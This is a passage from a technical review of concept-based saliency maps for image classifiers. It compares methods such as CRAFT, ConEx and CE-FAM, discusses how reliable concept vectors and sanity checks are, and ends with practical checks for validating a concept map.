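Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ contains the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Because no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For the English springer, a breed of dog, the three concepts shown seem to be eyes, noses and fluffy ears. The user has to work out what each concept is from the crops in which it is strongest.

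For a new photograph, Fel and colleagues keep $W$ fixed and look for the non-negative amounts $u$ that best reproduce its representation:

$$u(x) = \arg\min_{u\ge 0}\,\lVert h(x) - Wu\rVert^2.$$

The amount of one concept is a single number that depends on the image, so it can serve as an explanation target. However, $u$ comes from an iterative search, which is awkward to differentiate. Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which finds the derivative from the conditions the solution must satisfy rather than from the steps of the search. Any standard saliency method can then map the concept back to the pixels.

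This target differs from a dot product because the concepts compete. Suppose a layer has one feature for blue and one for ripples. Water has the vector $(1,1)$ and sky has $(1,0)$. A representation that contains amounts $u_w$ of water and $u_s$ of sky is

$$h = u_w(1,1) + u_s(1,0) = (u_w+u_s,\; u_w).$$

The amount of water therefore equals the second component, ripples, as long as both amounts are positive. A dot product with the water vector would also respond to the blue of the sky. The other concepts serve as a comparison set, so no one has to collect one.

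To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amounts by random numbers $m$, rebuild the activations and run the remaining layers to get the output $y$. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when the multipliers of all the other concepts stay fixed:

$$S_c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid m_{\text{others}})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

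A concept that the later layers ignore has an index of zero. The index includes interactions between concepts, which a single derivative would miss. But because the index is based on variance, which has no sign, a high value does not show whether the concept raises or lowers the class score.

A concept may also mix several things, in which case Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the refined one, people chose the refined group about 75% of the time.

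### Do discovered concepts help people?

Fel and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants studied a few images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images without an explanation. They compared their method with others, including ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into segments and groups them by their activations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the sessions.

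| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| ACE | 71 | 79 | 47 |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 85 | 85 | 53 |
| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 94 | 86 | 52 |

On the husky task, where the classifier had a known bias, the maps raised accuracy from 85% to 94%. They added about one point on the leaf task, and on the fox task people did worse with any of these explanations than with none. The benefit of locating a concept therefore seems to depend on the task, and it was largest where there was a bias to discover.

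The main drawback is that the discovered concepts have no names. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some are hard to label, and that users may see in the crops what they expected to see. The factorisation also needs many images from the class and has no unique solution, although the results varied little between runs.

### Starting from names

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from words, so every concept has a name. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for the golden retriever. A second model, GroundedSAM, outlines each attribute it finds in the images. Elisha and colleagues keep an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and the outlined regions cover enough of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet and 348 for an image collection of 200 bird species.

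The concept vector is again a difference of means, this time between 100 outlined segments of the concept and 100 segments of other concepts. At every layer, the method discards activations from outside the segment, so a vector for "yellow beak" should contain little of the sky behind the bird. It then computes a weighted sum of feature maps, as Visual-TCAV does, divides it by the strongest response of the mean example, and caps the result at 1. This puts maps from different images on one scale. Unlike Visual-TCAV, the method does not set the zero point at a typical comparison value, so weak responses can remain visible in images without the concept.

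To link a concept to the class, Elisha and colleagues multiply the concept map by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the activations. They also black out the region where the concept is strongest and measure the relative fall in the class probability. The final map sums the concept maps, weighted by these falls. Blacking out a yellow beak removes its shape as well as its colour, so the weight partly measures the importance of the region.

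The tests used convolutional networks on ImageNet and on collections of bird and dog images. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the final map had an insertion score of 59.1, against 58.0 for the best of eight other saliency methods and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 8.5, against 9.5 and 12.7. Both scores are for the sum of all the concepts, so they do not show whether the part of the map labelled "yellow beak" depends on yellow beaks.

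Two other experiments are more relevant to the individual concepts. Replacing the segment-based vectors with vectors built as in Visual-TCAV lowered the insertion score from 59.2 to 57.0, which suggests that cutting out the background helps. The other experiment measured the cosine similarity between each vector and new segments of its concept. The average was 0.55 with 10 examples, 0.68 with 50 and 0.69 with 100, so going beyond 50 added little. Vectors built from whole images averaged only 0.59 over three networks, though testing on segments favours vectors built from segments.

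In a study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right one of five candidates 72% of the time, compared with 58% for ACE. They could select up to three candidates, so neither figure is the accuracy of a single guess.

### Translating activations into an image-text model

With Kuroki and Yamasaki's *CE-FAM* (2025), the user chooses the concept by typing a word. A small network $f$, the translator, takes the pooled activations $z$ from several layers of the classifier and learns to reproduce CLIP's representation of the same image. For a ResNet50, it turns 3,840 activations into the 512 numbers that CLIP uses. The concept score for a text $t$ is the dot product

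$$S_t = f(z)\cdot e(t),$$

where $e(t)$ is CLIP's representation of the text. Grad-CAM with this target gives one map per layer, a weighted sum of the feature maps, and Kuroki and Yamasaki choose the layer that affects the score most. The classifier itself stays unchanged, and the training images need no concept labels.

To measure a concept's contribution to a class, one method selects the 20 feature maps in a layer that matter most to the concept score. It replaces these one by one with an average value and records how far the class probability falls. If the probability rises, the contribution is negative. In one photograph, a ResNet50 misclassified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and hiding the yellow regions corrected the prediction.

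That checks the explanation directly, but only in a single case. Kuroki and Yamasaki had no correct answers to measure the contributions against in general. Different concepts can also share feature maps. If "water" and "sky" depend on the same 20 maps, replacing those maps produces the same fall for both concepts, even if the classifier relies on only one.

They did measure the accuracy of the locations, using 63,305 images with outlined objects, parts, colours and materials. A map counted as a hit if its normalised overlap with the outline exceeded 0.5. The two competing methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, represent each concept by a single feature map. These are the hit rates when each method had to rely on its top-ranked map:

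| Classifier | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10.5% | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| ResNet18 | 7.1% | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 19.3% |

Combining feature maps clearly helped, especially in the vision transformer, but at least four in five maps still missed. The method did much better on whole ImageNet objects, with a 74% hit rate for the ResNet50. On colours it scored only 4%, against 15% for CLIP-Dissect. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few feature maps are enough to represent a colour and that adding more introduces noise.

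### Does a bird classifier rely on water?

Users of a convolutional bird classifier might suspect that it recognises terns partly by the water behind them. The table compares how the methods would address whether it does.

| Method | Who chooses "water"? | Images required | Can it report that water is absent from a photograph? | Does the result concern the tern score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-example concept target | The user | 10 to 60 of water, plus a comparison set | Yes, with a fixed scale | No |
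| Visual-TCAV | The user | About 30 of water and 500 random ones | Yes, the scale is built in | Yes, but only support for the class |
| CRAFT | The factorisation, and the user names it | Many that the classifier labels "tern" | Yes, if water is among the factors | Yes, but without a sign |
| ConEx | GPT-4o and the filters | Images of terns and other birds, with 100 segments per concept | Only roughly, because faint responses remain | Yes |
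| CE-FAM | The user, by typing the word | None of water, but a large varied set for the translator | Only with a threshold for the concept score | Yes, with a sign |

ConEx would probably never test whether water influenced the classifier's decision. GPT-4o might list a black cap and a forked tail, and even if it suggested water, the filter would probably reject it because water hardly overlaps with the bird. The filter keeps explanations focused on the object, a disadvantage when the suspected cause is the background. A user could supply "water" by hand, since Elisha and colleagues also ran the method with a predefined list of bird parts.

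CRAFT could reveal the water even if no one had suspected it beforehand. But if most of the tern crops show sea and sky together, the factorisation may merge them into one concept, and the user would have to decide what to call it. If no water concept appears, the classifier may still use water.

CE-FAM needs the least preparation for a new concept, but its result depends on CLIP and on the translator. Kuroki and Yamasaki observe that CLIP tends to respond to the most prominent features of an image, so it may miss water behind a large bird. ConEx also uses outside models, but only to choose and outline the examples. Its concept vectors come from the classifier's own activations.

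The contributions are not comparable between methods because each method measures something different. Visual-TCAV measures a share of the rise in the class score from a state with no activations. CRAFT measures a share of the variance in the class score under random changes, and CE-FAM measures the effect of replacing 20 feature maps. For the concept "water", a Visual-TCAV attribution of 0.3 would not mean the same thing as a CRAFT Sobol index of 0.3.

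Fewer methods are available if the bird classifier is a vision transformer. De Santis and colleagues leave transformers to future work because attention can carry information about the water into patches that show the bird. Elisha and colleagues compute only class-level results for transformers. CE-FAM produces maps by arranging the patch tokens in a grid, but each token can still contain information from other patches.

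For a convolutional network, someone who has already built a water vector from a few examples could add Visual-TCAV's attribution without collecting more water pictures. The extra computation is modest, since 20 steps of Integrated Gradients gave almost exactly the same ranking of images as 300 steps. The water pictures should not contain terns or other seabirds, or the attribution will credit water with evidence from the birds. Someone who does not yet suspect a particular concept could run CRAFT first, then use its most wave-like crops to choose examples for Visual-TCAV.

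## How reliable are concept saliency maps?

A heatmap for stripes can mislead a user in three ways, each of which needs its own tests. The concept vector may stand for something other than stripes, or the saliency method may misidentify the pixels that determine the concept score. Even if the map is correct, the user may wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the highlighted stripes to recognise a zebra.

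### Accurate vectors can represent the background

Users normally check a concept vector by its accuracy on new images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined how much one can conclude from this accuracy. They took 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, from Broden, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier on a late layer of a ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without.

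They then ran this classifier on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. They used these false positives as the examples for a second classifier, which was therefore trained without any images of the object. On new images, the second classifier still detected the objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original. The weight vectors of the two classifiers had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for sinks and toilets.

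Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the original classifiers depend heavily on features that merely accompany the object. The experiment shows that a vector can be fairly accurate without any examples of its concept, but not which features are responsible. The first classifier's outputs were used to select the images for the second, so their vectors would be similar whatever the first had learned. If the false positives for "horse" included cows, the second classifier might recognise horses by their legs and coats instead of the pasture.

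Changing the backgrounds gives better evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds with random images that didn't contain the concept. They also measured how much of the positive evidence for a concept lay inside the object's outline. The table shows the results for vectors built from pooled activations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

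| Concept vector | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Positive evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Weights trained to match the outlines | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of classifier and outline weights | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

With random backgrounds, the difference of means was barely better than guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may be because the pasted pictures look unnatural. But the vectors trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same pictures, so the other vectors must have relied more on the background.

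The scores in the last column may be less alarming than they look. A uniform map would score the share of the image that the object covers, which could be as little as 1% in this collection. Each cell in a late layer also draws on a large part of the image, so some of the evidence outside the object's outline may still come from the object.

### Maps that expose a bad vector

To find out what the vectors had picked up, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues drew concept localisation maps. These are dot-product maps with a constant added to every cell. If $v_{ij}$ is the part of the concept vector for cell $(i,j)$, $a_{ij}$ the activations there, $b$ the classifier's constant and $Z$ the number of cells, the map is

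$$m_{ij} = v_{ij}\cdot a_{ij} + \frac{b}{Z}.$$

The values add up to $v\cdot h + b$, the number whose sign decides whether the classifier reports the concept. A difference of means has no trained constant, so they put the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two sets:

$$b = -\tfrac12\,(v\cdot\bar h_+ + v\cdot\bar h_-).$$

This makes zero meaningful on the map, because a cell is positive only if it contributes more than an equal share of the score needed to report the concept.

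The maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and the road beneath them. For "building", many highlighted an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky in the corner indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling the activations made this much less common but didn't eliminate it. Convolutional networks can detect the edge of an image from the padding around it, so a feature map may encode position even after pooling. The images with the highest concept scores do contain buildings, so looking at them would not easily have revealed the focus on the corner.

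More examples may not help. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 250, classifier weights became more accurate, while the difference of means started well but stopped improving. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. This qualifies the earlier case for the difference of means, which Pahde and colleagues showed to be more robust to noise unrelated to the concept. A background that usually accompanies the concept is a different problem.

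The difference-of-means vectors for different objects were also more similar to one another than the classifier weights were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36 compared with 0.07. Maps made from these vectors can therefore look alike even when the two objects are unrelated.

Another of their measures needs a baseline to be interpreted. It records how little a change to the image moves the representation along the concept vector:

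$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v\cdot\Delta h|}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert},$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in the representation and $v$ has length one. When the background changed, $R$ was 0.957 for classifier weights and 0.913 for the difference of means. Both seem close to the ideal value of 1. But in a layer with 2,048 feature maps, a random vector would score at least 0.98, because it would be nearly at right angles to any change. Both vectors were therefore more sensitive to the background than a random direction.

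The vectors still had some value, since a small step along the "dog" vector raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. In several late layers, however, the same test gave no clear peak for dogs, although detection accuracy generally rises with depth. The most accurate layer is therefore not always the best one for a map. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate concept-based tools to give misleading results.

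### Aiming at the strongest patches

A good concept vector may still be a poor target for a particular photograph. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied this in transformers by taking the dot product of every token with a concept vector. Many tokens inside regions labelled with the concept scored no higher than tokens from images without it. Even in the best layers, on average only about 40% of the tokens in those regions scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept.

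Some maps also highlighted absent concepts. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" marked the same region. Only the animal map contained what Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators, tokens with extremely high scores that exceed a threshold chosen for each concept on labelled validation images.

They explain the extreme scores by attention heads that both detect a concept and strengthen it. In a simplified model with one such head, the concept score $s_i$ of token $i$ changes from one layer to the next as follows:

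$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(\gamma s_i s_j).$$

$\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants, and the softmax makes each token's weights add up to one. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens and so gains more.

For example, suppose eight tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. After one step, the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the lower two values has grown from 1 to 1.27, and the gap between the upper two has grown more, from 1 to 1.39. After many layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores shrink, but real networks seem to stop before this happens.

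The strongest token is a good indicator of whether a concept is present. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, detecting concepts by their strongest token gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens and 0.57 for the [CLS] token. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5 to 10% of scores from labelled regions.

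For heatmaps, Goldberg and colleagues compared two targets. The global target was the concept vector $v$, which was the same for every image. The local target was the mean of the SuperActivators in the image under study:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{|T(x)|}\sum_{i\in T(x)} z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $T(x)$ is the set of SuperActivators. Either way, the explained number was the average cosine similarity between the image's tokens and the target.

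They used nine saliency methods, including RISE, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that accepts images. With the global target, F1 against the human outlines on COCO ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 across methods. The local target matched or improved F1 for all nine methods and gave higher insertion and lower deletion scores for each. On COCO, its insertion scores were between 0.430 and 0.443 and its deletion scores between 0.003 and 0.006. In one photograph, the global map for "person" spread over jars and pans, while the local map concentrated on the person.

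The F1 results are more convincing than the insertion and deletion results, which tracked similarity to the target and so tested the two kinds of map against different numbers. As with COCOA's test against its own target, a good score shows only that the map fits the number it was made for. The local target has an advantage because it is made of tokens from the same image, and hiding those tokens is likely to reduce the similarity sharply.

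The local target also depends on the global vector, because that vector selects the tokens. If a vector for stripes has a large grass component, the strongest tokens may come from grass, and averaging them would produce a sharp map of the grass.

These results suggest a weakness in vectors averaged over whole images, although Goldberg and colleagues compared targets and not ways of building vectors. Suppose stripes cover 20% of the patches in the example images and shift the tokens there by a vector $s$. Grass covers 60% of the patches in the examples and 20% in the comparison images, and shifts its tokens by $b$. If the comparison images have no stripes, the difference of means is

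$$0.2\,s + (0.6-0.2)\,b = 0.2\,s + 0.4\,b.$$

Grass has twice the weight of stripes in the concept vector. If the vectors for stripes ($s$) and grass ($b$) are equally long and at right angles, the concept vector's cosine with $s$ is only 0.45, however many examples the user collects. Cropping the examples to their striped parts would raise the weight of $s$ and lower that of $b$. This calculation applies only loosely to the [CLS] token, which doesn't weight all patches equally, but a small concept can still be a minor part of what the token represents.

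### Randomising the network

A saliency method can produce an inaccurate map even for a good target, as the black-square experiment showed. One well-known test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes, as it should if it explains what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on an Inception v3 network, randomizing the weights layer by layer from the output down to the input.

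Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed nearly the same even when the whole network was random. Brocki and Chung had used Guided Backpropagation for some of their first concept maps.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so traces of the photograph remain in the map. The signs of the pixel scores changed almost at once, but a viewer who saw only absolute values would have missed this.

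In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

Later work showed that the randomisation test is less decisive than it seemed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that many test images show a single object in the middle. A random network may highlight the object because nothing else is there, and the correct map for the trained network looks much the same. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the two halves in a random network but only the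 espresso in the trained one. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the results from example maps, not a score.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One was with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two maps are. SSIM depends on how the values in the two maps vary together, so it rates two maps of pure noise as very different. A method that outputs only noise would therefore get an excellent result on these checks, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same flaw.

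The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain lake surface, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the originals. In tests that hid parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

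Researchers have since modified the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids biased similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results. The choice of measure still matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomisation, which suggests almost no change, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places.

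The test is still useful for detecting methods that ignore the network, but it can't rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting explanations, therefore recommends a randomisation test along with separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

The randomisation procedure also has to change for concept maps. The experimenter has to randomise the layers below the chosen representation, because the layers above it don't affect the concept score. The old concept vector has no meaning in the new latent space, so the experimenter then has to build a new one from the same examples. If the new map looks like the old one, the maps may reflect the photograph or the network's architecture more than what the network learned in training.

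### Hidden pixels and human outlines

Insertion, deletion and the CDAM benchmarks alter pixels and measure how a score changes. The altered images don't resemble the photographs the network was trained on. A grey square over a zebra's flank removes stripes but adds four sharp edges, and a row of narrow bars might even raise the stripes score. Blurring avoids hard edges but removes fine stripes before broad ones. Software that fills the removed area with plausible content may add new stripes.

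*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) raises two objections to deletion tests. No constant fill is guaranteed to remove a concept completely without affecting others. The altered input may also be far from the realistic images the network was trained on, and the network's output can be erratic on such inputs. Deletions in latent space have the same problem, since setting a component to zero may give a representation that no photograph would produce.

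Rejecting deletion tests altogether seems too strict for concept maps, because hiding a region is one of the few direct ways to check its influence on the score. If a result holds for several ways of filling the hidden region, and doesn't occur when the user hides other regions of the same size, it is reasonable evidence that the region influences the score.

Researchers can avoid using altered images by comparing maps with outlines drawn by people, but this measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the network. If a network detects boats partly by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight water and get a low score. A method that traces the main object will score well whatever the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images that look much like some saliency maps.

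The form of the outline can also distort the result. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Grad-CAM and its relatives located objects best on convolutional networks and most transformers when the test used bounding boxes. Tests with exact outlines showed that this advantage was largely an artefact of the boxes. A box around a large object covers much of the picture, so even an imprecise map can score well. The paper also found that a common measure of faithfulness hardly distinguished between the methods, so switching to that measure would not have solved the problem.

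Outlines are more useful for testing a concept vector. The localisation maps in *Probing the Probes* divide the concept score exactly among the cells of a layer, so a map that highlights the road when the concept is "car" indicates a fault in the vector rather than in how the score was divided.

### From location to decision

A user with a sound vector and an accurate map can still misread the map as an explanation of the class. Kumar and Ahuja tested explanations that do claim to account for the class score. Their measure, called Surrogate Faithfulness, treats an explanation as a formula for recomputing the network's output. If $P_k(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the representation and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the concept's importance for class $i$, the reconstructed class score is

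$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}P_k(h).$$

They compare the reconstructed scores with the real ones for all classes, both before and after conversion to probabilities. The probability error is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|,$$

averaged over the test images, where $p_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the reconstructed one. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities agree and 1 if they have nothing in common.

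The measure was tested on three explanations of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The first consisted of the classifier's own weights and had an error of 0, as it should. The second kept the concept vectors but randomised their importances, which raised the error to 0.862. The third randomised both and had an error of 0.883. An older measure, from a method called ICE, still gave the second explanation a perfect score because it didn't use the importances.

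The first two explanations have the same concept vectors, so they would produce identical concept saliency maps, but only the first reproduces the network's output.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically: CDISCO, ConceptSHAP, CRAFT, ICE, MCD, HU-MCD and sparse autoencoders. Each used five concepts per class. The last column shows how often the reconstruction and the network gave the highest score to the same class.

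| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Training vectors to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | Non-negative factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Subspaces instead of single vectors | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces from segmented images | 0.384 | 99.7% |
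| Sparse autoencoder | Learned list of directions | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction was off by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts fit other images poorly.

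The result depends on treating the importances as weights in a sum. CRAFT's importances are unsigned shares of variance meant for ranking concepts, so they were unlikely to reproduce class scores. The result shows that users can't calculate the output from CRAFT's explanation, but not that its ranking of concepts is wrong. The measure also applies only to the network's final linear layer.

The error figures don't apply to concept saliency maps, which aren't meant to explain the class score and have no importances to test. A dot-product map made directly before average pooling reproduces its target exactly, since its cells add up to the concept score. The figures would become relevant if someone presented maps for "stripes", "mane" and "grass" together as the reasons for the label "zebra". They would then need to give each concept a weight and show that the weighted concept scores predict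 the class score.

### Checking a new concept map

These results suggest six checks for a user who has built a stripes vector from a few dozen images:

1. Test the vector on new images, including unusual ones. Striped fabric and striped fish should score high, and plain horses on grass should score low. If accuracy is good on typical photographs but poor on these, the vector probably encodes the setting.

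2. Resample the example set. Split the examples and the comparison images at random into halves, build a vector from each half and calculate the cosine $r$ between the two vectors. Under the assumptions used earlier for the number of examples, the vector from all the images has a cosine of about
$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$
with the direction that unlimited images of the same kind would give. For $r=0.6$ this is 0.87. Regions that appear in the map for only one half are unreliable. A background shared by all the examples will survive this check, because both halves contain it.

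3. Compare the map with maps for random concept vectors. Replace the examples with an equal number of random photographs, repeat this 19 times and scale all the vectors to the same length. Before looking at any map, outline the region where the stripes are. If the random vectors are no different from the real one, the real one has a 1 in 20 chance of giving that region the highest total. Vectors made from photographs are a stricter comparison than lists of random numbers, because they share the usual structure of the network's representations.

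4. Make maps for images without the concept. A plain horse in the same field is a better test than an empty sky. The target should be a dot product, because the contributions in a cosine map add up to zero and some region will look hot in almost any picture.

5. Use one colour scale for all the maps. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to run from −1 to 1 and noted that this hides what the pixel scores add up to. With a common scale, such as the one in Visual-TCAV, a weak map for the horse will look weak.

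6. Hide the highlighted region and recompute the concept score. Do this with at least two fills, such as a blurred copy and the average colour of the surroundings, and compare the result with hiding other regions of the same size. The stripes score should fall clearly more for the highlighted region. The user can record the zebra score at the same time, but covering the flank hides its shape as well as its stripes.
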